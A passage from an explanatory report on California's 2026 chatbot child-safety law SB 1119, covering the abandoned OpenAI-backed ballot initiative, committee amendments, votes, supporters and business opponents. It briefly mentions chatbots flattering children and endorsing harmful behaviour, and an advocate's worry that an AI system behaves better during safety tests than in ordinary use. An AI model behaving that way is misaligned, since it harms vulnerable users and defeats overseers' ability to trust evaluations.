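The groups also objected to an exception for "business purposes" in the initiative's rule against selling or sharing children's data. They feared it would let companies train models on children's conversations. The initiative gave parents a control over training, but parents would have had to find it and use it. The groups complained, too, that companies could substitute their own age estimates for the age signal under AB 1043. They wanted audit reports to be public, but the measure would have kept them confidential.

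Some of the letter's points are weaker. The groups wrote that OpenAI was probably exempt from the data rule because it was a nonprofit, but by then California and Delaware had agreed to let the company restructure, and CalMatters had reported its plan to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company. The groups also wrote that a company would have to be certain that a child "will" suffer harm before alerting a parent, but the text required only a "material risk" of harm. They objected more convincingly that the measure let a company withhold an alert if it had a reasonable basis to believe that telling the parent was not in the child's best interest, without explaining how to decide that.

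The groups' last objection was that the law would be hard to update as AI changed. The two-thirds requirement for amendments may have mattered less than they feared, since SB 1119 later passed both houses with far more than two-thirds of the vote. But every amendment would also have had to further the initiative's purposes, and companies could have argued in court that a stricter rule did not.

John Bennett, CITED's director, also complained to KQED that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying alongside him (LAist republished the story as *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). Bennett was puzzled that Steyer had started from a compromise, because advocates usually propose a very strong initiative and then use it to bargain in the Legislature.

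Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's "strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law", whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the objections one by one. OpenAI did not comment in time for the story.

### How the initiative ended

The campaign stopped within days. On February 10, the Attorney General issued the official title and summary, which the sponsors needed before they could collect signatures. On February 12, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) said they were glad OpenAI had decided "not to go through with" the initiative and promised to oppose any legislation that mirrored it.

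The best-known protest came five weeks later, on March 18, when child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations sent OpenAI an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which signed the letter, said the coalition wanted OpenAI to withdraw the initiative fully. The signers noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and cited the company's own disclosure that more than a million users a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They wrote that a company with such a record "does not get to write the rules".

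Critics had already welcomed the decision in February, so the letter can't have caused it, but the letter may have been meant to make it final. The initiative still had its official title, so the sponsors could in principle have resumed the campaign, although they had little time left. The state recommended submitting signatures by April 17 so that officials could verify a sample before the June 25 deadline. The possibility of a revival could also have given OpenAI some leverage over legislators.

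It is unclear whether the sponsors formally withdrew the measure. In July, Assembly privacy committee staff wrote that the sponsors had put it "on hold", and by then it was too late for the November ballot. Common Sense Media had turned from the ballot measure to legislation by March 26, the day after Padilla added the full provisions to SB 1119. In its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI Chatbots* (2026), Steyer endorsed the legislators' proposal and promised to help "get it across the finish line".

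### What SB 1119 took from the initiative

According to committee staff, SB 1119 and its twin bill, AB 2023, were meant to build on the initiative's framework. SB 1119 also borrowed from the initiative's wording. Both required companies to consider five things in a risk assessment: the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and research and regulatory guidance. Both required a published child safety policy, a crisis protocol, tests of whether families could find the safety features, and a way for outsiders to report incidents. Both also set the first audits for no earlier than 180 days after the Attorney General adopted regulations.

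Legislators made this framework considerably stricter. The table compares the initiative with the June 25 version of SB 1119, which the Assembly privacy committee considered before the final August amendments.

| | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | SB 1119, June 25 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that companies must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, illegal discrimination |
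| Alerts to parents with linked accounts | "In a timely manner", with an exception for the child's best interest | Within 12 hours |
| Memory across conversations | Parents can control it | Off until a parent allows it |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Parents can block access for | Children under 13 | Children under 16 |
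| Maximum civil penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Lawsuits by families | No | Yes, for actual harm |
| Audit reports | Confidential | Confidential |

SB 1119 combined rules on chatbots' behavior from the initiative and AB 1064. Its rules against claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and soliciting gifts have close counterparts in the initiative, while those on excessive sycophancy, alcohol and unlicensed treatment resemble AB 1064's. The bill directly answered Newsom's complaint about a ban by dropping AB 1064's condition for offering a chatbot to children at all. A company could offer one if it assessed the risks and took measures against the listed behavior.

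The initiative's sponsors and its critics could therefore both support the bill. Encode AI had promised to oppose legislation that mirrored the initiative, but by July it backed the bill, though it wanted stronger provisions. Children Now, which also supported the bill, told the committee that the initiative had contained "numerous loopholes" and "partial protections". OpenAI (2026) endorsed the bill on August 28 and linked it to its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act".

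### Why opponents also preferred the Legislature

Committee staff wrote in July that SB 1119's supporters and opponents seemed to agree that the Legislature was a far better place than the ballot to settle the issue. The staff did not give the opponents' reasons, but several are easy to infer.

An initiative's sponsors fix its wording before the campaign, and voters can only accept or reject it. OpenAI had helped shape the merged measure, but the startups and other technology companies that would have had to follow it had no comparable role. If a definition proved unworkable, those companies would have faced the same obstacles to changing it that worried children's advocates. Fighting the measure could also have been expensive. According to CalMatters, Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on the campaign for Proposition 22, their successful 2020 initiative on drivers' employment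 status.

In the Legislature, opponents could ask for changes at every hearing and then ask the governor for a veto. This had worked in 2025, when legislators removed the audits from SB 243 and narrowed AB 1064, which Newsom then vetoed.

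## How did the bill move through the Senate and the Assembly?

The Legislature worked on two copies of the proposal at once. Padilla introduced SB 1119 in the Senate on February 17, 2026, and Wicks and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2023 in the Assembly the same day. Over the next six months, committees in both houses considered both bills, and the authors copied changes from one to the other. SB 1119 never came close to losing a vote, but the committees influenced its wording a good deal.

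### Why there were two bills

In 2025, Padilla and Bauer-Kahan each carried a chatbot bill, and Newsom signed Padilla's but vetoed Bauer-Kahan's. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1119, *Companion chatbots* (2026), the two new bills grew out of meetings in both houses with interested groups after the veto.

The committee did not explain why this took two bills, but having two had practical advantages. The Senate and the Assembly could both start in April, whereas a single bill would not have reached the second house's committees until about June. If one bill stalled, the other might still pass. The previous year's authors also each kept a bill and supported the other's. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) lists Padilla as that bill's principal coauthor.

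The authors amended both bills on March 25. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced the changes as "joint legislative efforts". The new text of SB 1119 already had the main parts of the eventual law, but several provisions were tougher or less finished:

- Operators had to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage. The bill called this "ephemeral mode".
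- Outside auditors had to check every operator once a year, under rules that the Attorney General would write.
- Private advocacy groups could receive audit reports.
- Prosecutors could seek civil penalties, but the bill did not yet give an amount.
- Every reply that broke the rules counted as a separate violation, so one long conversation could have produced hundreds.

### What the Senate committees changed

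The Senate's privacy committee heard SB 1119 on April 20. Its staff had collected reports of harm, including the cases of Adam Raine and a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself while using Character.AI. They also quoted a December 2025 letter in which more than 40 attorneys general complained to AI companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children and encouraging violence.

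In the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), staff proposed a list of amendments that the author "may wish to consider". Padilla accepted them. The Judiciary Committee's staff called the changes minor, but some affected what companies would have to do:

- An operator that did not want to determine its users' ages could give everyone the children's protections instead.
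- Several duties that had applied to "users" now applied to "child users".
- Invasions of privacy and discrimination counted as harms under the bill only if they violated state or federal law.
- Operators had to reduce any reasonably foreseeable risk to children, even one that their own assessment had missed.
- Operators had to take measures against chatbots encouraging drug or alcohol use or disordered eating.
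- Parents with linked accounts had to receive an alert within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk. The earlier limit was apparently 24 hours, a figure that TechNet still used in a later letter.
- Advocacy groups could no longer receive audit reports.
- The bill now set maximum civil penalties, of $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child.

The penalties followed amendments to AB 2023. The rule on separate violations also became much narrower, covering only failures to tell a child that the chatbot was an AI system.

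The changes gave something to both sides. Industry groups had asked for the references to existing privacy and discrimination law, in almost the same words, and had objected to sharing the audits. Children's advocates got a broader duty to reduce risks and faster alerts. The committee approved the bill 7–0 without addressing two larger disagreements: whether "severe" emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was a workable standard, and whether the bill should ban emotional manipulation outright.

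The Senate Judiciary Committee met the next day and left the general policy to the privacy committee. Its staff examined two legal questions, starting with whether the bill's notice and advertising rules complied with the First Amendment. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as that a chatbot is not human. They also allow limits on truthful advertising if the government has a substantial interest and designs the limit carefully. Staff thought SB 1119 met both tests. An advertisement inside a friendly conversation can feel like a friend's advice, and staff compared discovering one to learning that your best friend had been paid to suggest a restaurant.

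They did ask for one change to the bill, which prohibited targeting advertising at a child. The committee added the words "using data about the child", which made the ban narrower but also clearer. Courts had found that parts of the Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier California law on children's online privacy and safety, were too vague, and staff wanted SB 1119 to avoid the same problem.

The other question was whether the Attorney General could keep audit reports from the public. Staff accepted this confidentiality because California already protects businesses' proprietary information from disclosure. The committee approved the bill 13–0, and on April 28 the Senate added both committees' amendments to the text.

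The Judiciary staff did not discuss the bill's most obvious restriction on speech, its list of things a chatbot should not say to a child. No committee in either house examined that list closely until July.

### What the bill would cost

The Senate Committee on Appropriations did not give a dollar total for the bill's costs. It expected costs from the Attorney General's work on regulations and annual reports, and "significant to major" pressure on the courts if families and prosecutors filed new lawsuits. The amount would depend on the number of operators and violations and the time each case took, but the committee did not know how many operators California had. It cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide.

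California does not fund its courts according to their workload, so new cases would not automatically bring them more money, but could lead them to ask for more. The committee noted that the governor's proposed budget included $70 million from the General Fund as general support for the trial courts. This figure was not an estimate of what SB 1119 would cost.

The estimate became outdated in August, when amendments removed the Attorney General's duties to write audit regulations and publish annual reports, the only two costs the committee had listed for that office. The enacted law still requires the Attorney General to set up a way for consumers to submit complaints, and the possible cost to the courts remains.

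The committee released SB 1119 from its suspense file on May 14 by a vote of 6–0. The full Senate passed the bill 39–0 on May 19, with one member not voting.

### AB 2023 goes to the Senate

AB 2023 met more resistance in its own house, the Assembly. The privacy committee approved it 13–2 in the same week that Maria Raine came to Sacramento to testify and SB 1119 passed its first two committees. The full Assembly passed it 66–8 on May 26, according to the legislative record, although Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026), dated May 27, describes the vote as happening "today". Steyer especially praised the independent audits because he did not trust companies "to grade their own homework".

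The Senate's privacy committee approved AB 2023 by 7–1 on June 15 and asked for amendments. The next version, dated June 17, added the exemptions for colleges and employers, which were carried over to SB 1119 on June 25.

AB 2023 then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved it 13–0 on June 23. The committee's second analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026), described the two bills as "virtually identical" and quoted opponents who said the bill's authors had still not fixed all the confusion between children and other users. For example, the bill's definition of an operator could include a company that served only adults. The authors addressed this in the final text.

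### What the Assembly committees examined

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1119 on June 16. Its staff focused on enforcement. To sue, a family would have to show that a violation had caused a child "actual harm". As an example, the committee described a chatbot that discourages a child from telling an adult about a health concern, after which the child has a mental health episode.

The Children's Advocacy Institute and another group, Parent Collective, wanted California to copy three enforcement provisions from a New York chatbot bill, SB 9051. Staff were mostly unconvinced:

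- **Joint and several liability** lets an injured person collect the full damages from any one of several responsible companies. California already allows this for economic losses, such as medical bills, but a 1986 law limits each company's share of other damages. Staff concluded that New York's provision would not work the same way in California.
- **A ban on waivers** would stop companies from using contracts to escape liability. Staff thought it was probably unnecessary, since courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that are against public policy, but said Padilla could add one to be safe.
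- **A rebuttable presumption** would apply when a child engaged in self-harm after a chatbot had encouraged it. The court would assume that the chatbot had caused the injury unless the company presented evidence to disprove it. Staff agreed that this would help families, but worried that the courts would seem to favor one side.

The enacted law contains none of the three provisions. The presumption would probably have made the biggest difference, because a family that can show what a chatbot wrote may still struggle to prove that it caused a death, particularly if the child was already unwell.

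Staff also thought the required notices would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. However, the two judiciary committees gave conflicting accounts of *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2026 ruling on the Age-Appropriate Design Code. The Assembly's staff wrote that the appeals court had blocked the Code as an unconstitutional content-based regulation of speech. The Senate's staff wrote that the court had rejected that argument as a challenge to the whole law, although parts of it remained blocked. The Code, like SB 1119, required companies to assess risks to children, so under the Assembly's reading, SB 1119's risk assessments would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the committee's discussion of notices suggested.

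The committee approved the bill 10–1. Its chair, Ash Kalra, is also one of SB 1119's coauthors.

The Assembly's privacy committee examined the bill in the most detail, on July 1. Staff explained how language models work and why training them on human feedback can make them flatter users. They cited a Stanford study in *Science*, which found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. Even a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They also trusted such systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

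Staff then addressed a question the judiciary committees had left out, whether a state can restrict what a chatbot writes. They argued that the First Amendment protects people, and that a language model composes its replies piece by piece rather than passing on a message a person wrote in advance. They relied partly on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that a system's output may have less protection when it is less connected to a human choice. A federal judge in Florida had also rejected a free speech argument for dismissing the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, though the parties later settled.

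The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged the counterargument that a company can shape a model so carefully that its replies express the views of the people who built it. No court had settled the matter. Staff added that most of what SB 1119 targeted would probably be illegal if an adult said it to a child. That is a good argument about sexual content or encouragement of suicide, but a much weaker one about flattery, since adults can legally flatter children.

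Staff suggested four changes:

- Bring the bill closer to New York's, with a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship.
- Remove conflicts between SB 1119 and SB 243, such as their different rules on reminders.
- Match the audit rules to those in two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.
- Clarify the definition of sycophancy.

The committee passed the bill 12–2 without requiring these changes. The final text in August reflected all four concerns, though it did not include every suggestion in full.

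SB 1119 then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which put it on the suspense file on August 5 and released it on August 13 by a vote of 11–1, with three members not voting.

### Why SB 1119 became the law

The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 6–1 to release AB 2023 on the same day. Both bills were then waiting for a floor vote in their second house.

The Assembly amended SB 1119 on August 17 and again on August 28, but the last version of AB 2023 in CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) is from June 17. The authors had evidently chosen SB 1119 for the final negotiations by mid-August. After the August 28 amendment, SB 1119 was ready for a vote and AB 2023 was an outdated copy of it. On August 30, at Padilla's request, the Senate moved AB 2023 to the inactive file, a list of bills that their authors are not pursuing. Padilla was the bill's principal coauthor in the Senate, so his request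 is not a sign of a dispute with Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. AB 2023 died when the session ended the next day.

It is less clear why the authors preferred Padilla's bill. A likely reason is that Newsom had promised to build on SB 243, Padilla's law. The final SB 1119 amended SB 243 directly, whereas AB 2023 would only have added a new chapter beside it. Vote counting doesn't explain the choice, since both bills had to pass both houses. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan gave up little by this choice, because they had also authored SB 1119.

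### Who voted against it

The Assembly passed SB 1119 on August 31 by 64–4, and the Senate concurred 39–0. The Senate had also voted 39–0 in May, but on a substantially different text.

| Stage | SB 1119 | AB 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy committee, first house | Senate, 7–0 | Assembly, 13–2 |
| Floor, first house | Senate, 39–0 | Assembly, 66–8 |
| Privacy committee, second house | Assembly, 12–2 | Senate, 7–1 |
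| Judiciary committee, second house | Assembly, 10–1 | Senate, 13–0 |
| Appropriations committee, second house | Assembly, 11–1 | Senate, 6–1 |
| Floor, second house | Assembly, 64–4 | No vote |
| Concurrence | Senate, 39–0 | No vote |

Opposition varied more by house than by bill. Every Assembly vote in the table had at least one no vote, while neither bill received more than one no vote at any stage in the Senate.

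No senator voted against SB 1119, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2026) records no vote from Republicans Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto in the privacy committee, or from Seyarto in Appropriations. Not voting can be a quiet way to oppose a bill. It hurts a California bill as much as voting no, because passage requires a majority of all a house's members, not just those who vote. Republicans Roger Niello and Suzette Valladares supported the bill in Judiciary, as did Megan Dahle in Appropriations. On the floor in May, all but one senator voted for it.

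The Assembly's Republicans were divided. Kate Sanchez, a coauthor, was the only Republican among SB 1119's nine authors and coauthors. According to FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2026), she and at least four other Republicans (Phillip Chen, Leticia Castillo, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson) voted for AB 2023 in May. The August vote in Appropriations looks more partisan. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2026) lists 11 Democrats and four Republicans as members, and the result was 11 votes in favor, one against and three not cast. These totals are consistent with a party-line split but don't prove there was one.

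The bill's action history does not list the four Assembly members who voted no on August 31. The committee analyses don't explain individual members' votes either, since staff summarize the arguments of organizations, not legislators. The four may have shared the business groups' concerns about cost and vague wording.

Opposition in the Assembly also shrank less than the votes against the bills suggest. Eight members voted against AB 2023 in May and four against SB 1119 in August, but if every seat was filled, the number not voting doubled from six to 12. Some of those 12 may have been away from the floor on the busy last day of the session.

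The change from the previous year was clearer in the Senate, where SB 1119 met less open opposition than Padilla's first chatbot law, though it was stricter. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) shows that senators had concurred in the earlier law by 33 to 3.

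## Which organizations backed the bill, and what does the figure of 250 count?

A circulating figure puts the coalition behind SB 1119 at about 250 organizations, but the figure's origin is unclear. Nobody appears to have published the names or explained who counted them, when, or whether the organizations signed one letter or wrote separately. The Assembly privacy committee listed ten supporters on July 1, two months before the bill passed.

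Both numbers could be right, because a campaign and a committee count different things. But the larger one is unconfirmed, and most public information about why supporters backed the bill comes from a much smaller group.

### Where the figure could come from

When the bill passed, its authors did not say how many organizations supported it. In their August 31 statement, published by the California State Senate, they reported the vote totals in both houses and wrote that they had worked "side by side with families and children's advocates".

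On the day Newsom signed the bill, Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, called it "more broadly supported" than a social media law signed with it, and noted that even OpenAI supported it. We can't infer much from this comparison about how many organizations backed the chatbot bill. It may have looked broadly supported partly because it had fewer critics like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had urged Newsom to veto the social media bill.

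The figure of 250 most likely comes from a sign-on letter, which one organization writes and others sign. Children Now, a California advocacy group, organizes such letters through the Children's Movement of California, which Children Now (2025) describes as a network of more than 6,000 organizations and individuals. Children Now had supported SB 1119 since at least April 2026, and 250 signatures would be ordinary for a network of that size. This is only a guess based on the group's work on other bills, and Common Sense Media or the bill authors' offices could also have kept a count.

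A count like this can come from signatures on a single letter, as it did for AB 1043, the 2025 law on age signals. More than 380 organizations signed the network's letter to Newsom, according to Children Now's *Over 380 Organizations Demand Governor Newsom Protect Kids’ Mental Health Online* (2025). In the letter, sent on September 23 after the Legislature had passed the bill, they asked him to sign it.

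AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed that fall, reportedly had the support of nearly 70 groups. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* describes them as a mix of technology safety groups, religious organizations, mental health professionals and government officials. If the figure of 250 is accurate, SB 1119's coalition was more than three times as large as AB 1064's but much smaller than AB 1043's. The comparison is meaningful only if the campaigns counted supporters in the same way. Also, a group that signs a network's letter has done less than one that writes its own.

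### Who was on the official lists

The committees' lists of supporters are short, but readers can check each name. The Senate privacy committee listed five supporters in April. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed ten in July, and its staff discussed five more organizations that supported the bill or would if legislators amended it. The table includes all 15.

| Organization | Kind | April 20 | July 1 |
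|---|---|---|---|
| California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) | Technology policy | Support | Support |
| Encode AI | Technology policy | Support | Support |
| Transparency Coalition.ai | Technology policy | Support | Support |
| Children Now | Child advocacy | Support | Support |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | Parents | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Child advocacy | Not listed | Support |
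| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Technology policy | Not listed | Support; asked for changes |
| Project Liberty | Technology policy | Not listed | Support |
| Los Angeles Unified School District | Schools | Not listed | Support |
| Alameda County Office of Education | Schools | Not listed | Support |
| California Catholic Conference | Religious | Not listed | Support in the text, but not on the list |
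| Children's Advocacy Institute | Child advocacy | Opposed | Support if amended |
| Parent Collective | Parents | Not listed | Support if amended |
| CFT | Teachers' union | Not listed | Support if amended |
| Oakland Privacy | Privacy | Not listed | Support if amended |

The April list omits Common Sense Media, although Steyer had publicly promised on March 26 to help pass the legislation. The organization probably had not sent the committee a valid letter in time. An organization's absence from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that it did not support the bill.

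In June, the Assembly Judiciary Committee described the supporters as children's advocacy groups and technology reform organizations. The July list, two weeks later, also included the country's second-largest school district, a county education office and the Catholic Conference. It still included no doctors, although Common Sense Media had named the American Academy of Pediatrics in California among the most vocal supporters of AB 1064. Pediatricians may well have supported SB 1119 too, in letters to someone else or at another stage.

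The list also included organizations that had disagreed a few months earlier. Four of the eight groups that attacked Common Sense Media's joint ballot initiative with OpenAI in February were on the July list with Common Sense Media: CITED, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. A fifth, the Children's Advocacy Institute, was a conditional supporter. The other three, Tech Oversight California, Kapor Center Advocacy and Protect Young Eyes, were not on the list.

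### Why a campaign can count so many more

A joint letter can account for most of the difference between ten and 250. A committee may record a joint letter as a single letter, so hundreds of signatures could add just one name to an official list. A letter to the governor adds no names to the list, because the committees have finished their work by then. Newsom signed SB 1119 ten days after it passed, which left little time to organize such a letter from scratch, but a campaign could have collected the signatures earlier.

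Supporters were harder to count because there were two bills. On July 20, Deb (2026) wrote a letter for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supporting both AB 2023 and SB 1119. The letter was addressed to Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, and its subject line mentions only AB 2023. A campaign would reasonably count the Omidyar Network as a supporter of SB 1119, but a committee clerk who sorted letters by subject line might not.

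Campaigns also tend to add supporters over time, whereas a committee's list covers one hearing. The Omidyar Network wrote in support after the July list, and OpenAI endorsed the bill on August 28. Adding both to the 15 organizations in the table gives 17, including the four whose support was still conditional in July. The 17 may not all have supported the same text, because the Assembly amended the bill twice in August. A cumulative total can include groups that endorsed an early version and never commented on the final one.

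Separate letters are not always independent either. The Transparency Coalition's April letter and CITED's later one summarize the bill in almost the same words and order, from measures against "suicidal ideation, sycophancy, and isolation" to the rules on audits. The authors' statement to the committee has a similar list. The organizations were probably working from a shared fact sheet, which is normal in a campaign, so even a list of individually submitted letters can overstate how many organizations analyzed a bill for themselves.

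### What the supporters argued

CITED made the fullest case for the bill in the passages that the Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted in July. It wrote that children deserved better than to be "data points in someone else's business model", and gave an example of how that model could harm them. If a teenager writes that they feel worthless and want to disappear, a flattering chatbot may reinforce the feeling instead of directing them to help.

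CITED called this behavior "a curated design choice", but committee staff wrote in the same analysis that developers can produce flattery by accident when they train a model on people's ratings. The difference affects how much blame the companies deserve. It matters less for the bill, which required companies to take measures against excessive flattery whether or not they had intended it.

Privacy was CITED's other main concern. Children who form an emotional relationship with a chatbot are likely to tell it intimate things, and companies can use those conversations to train models or sell advertising. CITED called the use for advertising "the ultimate commodification of intimacy". It also supported the bill's strict default settings because parents can't keep up with every new control.

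The Transparency Coalition argued that children are more likely than adults to see a chatbot as almost human and therefore to trust it. It cited an investigation by Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health, which found that safeguards in the chatbots they tested did not adequately prevent inappropriate content, encouragement of harmful behavior or replies that worsened mental health conditions.

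The Omidyar Network grew out of its founder's work in Silicon Valley and has committed nearly $2 billion to its causes. Deb made a more business-friendly case for the bills, calling them a "measured approach" that would not prohibit innovation or limit beneficial uses of AI. Deb particularly valued the risk assessments, because they would make companies look for dangers in a chatbot's design before children got hurt.

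The supporters' letters contain several large numbers:

- CITED wrote that more than half of students had used chatbots for homework and that 20 percent had had a romantic relationship with AI.
- Deb cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions at least once and more than half used them a few times a month.
- Deb also cited a study by Aura, a digital safety company, which found that nearly one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interactions and relationships.

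These figures show that chatbot use is common among teenagers, but they do not measure how often anyone comes to harm. As evidence of harm, supporters cited individual tragedies and tests such as the one with Stanford. Common Sense Media produced or helped produce both the 72 percent survey and the Stanford investigation, two of the main pieces of evidence in other groups' letters. The evidence therefore came from fewer sources than the number of supporters might suggest, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

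Staff briefly reported that the Los Angeles school district and the Catholic Conference agreed that the bill contained important protections for children. The district might have to comply with the law itself if it gives its high school students a companion chatbot, because the exemption for educational chatbots doesn't cover high schools.

### The advocates who wanted a stronger bill

In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute was the only children's group among the bill's eight listed opponents. The other seven represented businesses. The Institute objected to the bill's definition of harm because it thought California should not limit itself to preventing severe harm. Several of the business groups objected to the same definition because they thought no one could tell what "severe" emotional harm meant.

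The Institute's larger demand was a ban on emotional manipulation. It wrote that no law was adequate if it let companies manipulate children into returning "over and over to their chatbots". It also wanted risk assessments to address "the AI cheating", presumably meaning a system that behaves better during a safety test than in ordinary use. The bill already offered some protection against this by requiring companies to consider data from actual use as well as their own tests.

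The April amendments partly met the Institute's position by widening companies' duty to reduce risks, but they kept the word "severe" in the definition. By July, the Institute was offering to support the bill if legislators made further changes.

New York legislators had meanwhile passed a chatbot bill. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supported it, the bill would prohibit chatbots from simulating human relationships with minors or encouraging them to keep conversations secret. New York's attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. The Institute and Parent Collective asked California to adopt parts of that bill. They could now point to wording that another legislature had accepted instead of arguing for a general principle. Some of that wording came from California's AB 1064, which New York's bill built on.

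CFT, a union of teachers and other school employees, wanted a "clear, affirmative prohibition" on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill without conditions, made a similar request. It also asked legislators to ban training on children's conversations and the use of unpredictable rewards to keep children engaged. Such rewards are part of what keeps people playing slot machines.

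Assembly staff took up the request about intimacy and suggested that Padilla bring the bill closer to New York's. The advocates got part of what they wanted. According to the authors' summary of the final bill, published by the California State Senate, companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play and against emotionally manipulative replies that tend to foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. The summary doesn't list friendship or affection, so a chatbot can apparently still be warm toward a 14-year-old, provided the company takes those measures.

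A complete ban on simulated friendship would have been hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which applies to chatbots partly because they can sustain a relationship. Many companies would probably have found it easier to exclude children than to remove every trace of friendship for them, and Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that result. A homework assistant does not need to act like a friend, as supporters of a ban could point out, but a company would still have to decide when encouragement and a friendly tone become friendship, and a court might disagree.

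The Institute and Parent Collective had less success with enforcement. The final law contains none of the three New York provisions they had asked the Assembly Judiciary Committee to copy.

Oakland Privacy, a local group concerned with surveillance and personal data, wanted the law to protect all users, not just children. It also wanted audits every two years instead of every year, which would have made the bill easier on companies. A position of "support if amended" therefore doesn't always mean that an organization wants stricter rules throughout.

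The final law was still written for children, but some adults may also benefit. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Oakland Privacy doesn't deserve credit for this choice, because the Senate privacy committee had added it in April. How many adults benefit will depend on how many companies choose to protect everyone instead of determining users' ages.

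### How much the numbers mattered

Large sign-on letters have a mixed record in California. According to Children Now's *More than 640 Pro-Kid organizations across California fought for equity*, more than 640 organizations asked Newsom to sign SB 682, a bill on racial disparities in childhood disease. He vetoed it, though he wrote that his administration strongly supported closing those gaps. In August 2025, more than 600 organizations signed a letter for SB 363, a bill on health insurers' decisions. The bill did not pass that year, but legislators carried it over to 2026. Children Now's *600+ Pro-Kid Organizations Unite to Make Sure Kids Get the Care* credits the letter with helping to keep the bill under consideration.

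AB 1043 had far fewer signatures than either bill and became law. In New York, the chatbot bill that California's advocates wanted to copy passed with endorsements from just over 20 organizations and more than 300 mental health practitioners. These cases show that the backing of 250 organizations would not have guaranteed Newsom's signature. They are too few to show that letters are useless, especially since organizers may work hardest to collect names when they expect a bill to fail.

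The variety of supporters may have helped SB 1119 more than their number. A legislator who distrusts technology policy groups might still listen to a school district or the Catholic Conference. It also helped that Common Sense Media and the critics of its ballot initiative now supported the same bill. If they had still been fighting, opponents could have argued that even children's advocates disagreed on how to keep children safe.

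A count of supporters also leaves out who negotiated the bill. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that OpenAI worked with the bill's authors. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Of these five companies, only OpenAI is among the 17 supporters identified above. Companies could get a hearing without hundreds of allies because they could explain what their products could do and what they would oppose.

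Advocates' influence is easier to see in particular changes to the text. Assembly staff suggested prohibiting simulated intimacy in response to requests from CFT, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, none of which was on the official list of supporters. But it is hard to say how much these groups influenced the final wording, because Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee whose staff made the suggestion, had already tried to restrict sexual and manipulative chatbots in AB 1064. The advocates may mainly have given her a reason to pursue those restrictions again.

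## Who opposed the bill, and how strong were their objections?

By July 2026, all the organizations formally opposing SB 1119 represented businesses or accountants, and most were asking for changes rather than the bill's defeat. In some of their objections, they exaggerated what the bill required. In others, they pointed out drafting mistakes or rules that companies would have struggled to follow, and committee staff acted on several of these.

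### The opponents and their positions

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the largest group. Four other organizations signed its letters: CCIA, the Civil Justice Association of California (which campaigns to limit lawsuits), the Insights Association (which represents market researchers) and the Software Information Industry Association. CalChamber's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), sent on April 14, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and praised it for letting children use AI with protections. The groups had been much less friendly to AB 1064 the year before. CCIA (2025) and its allies thanked legislators in an August 2025 letter for improving that bill but still opposed it outright.

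TechNet wrote separately, as did the American Innovators Network (AIN), which represents startups. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants (CalCPA) joined the opponents by mid-May because of the bill's rules on who could do audits.

| Organization | April 20 | May 14 | June 16 | July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber and its four co-signers | Opposed | Opposed | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
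| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
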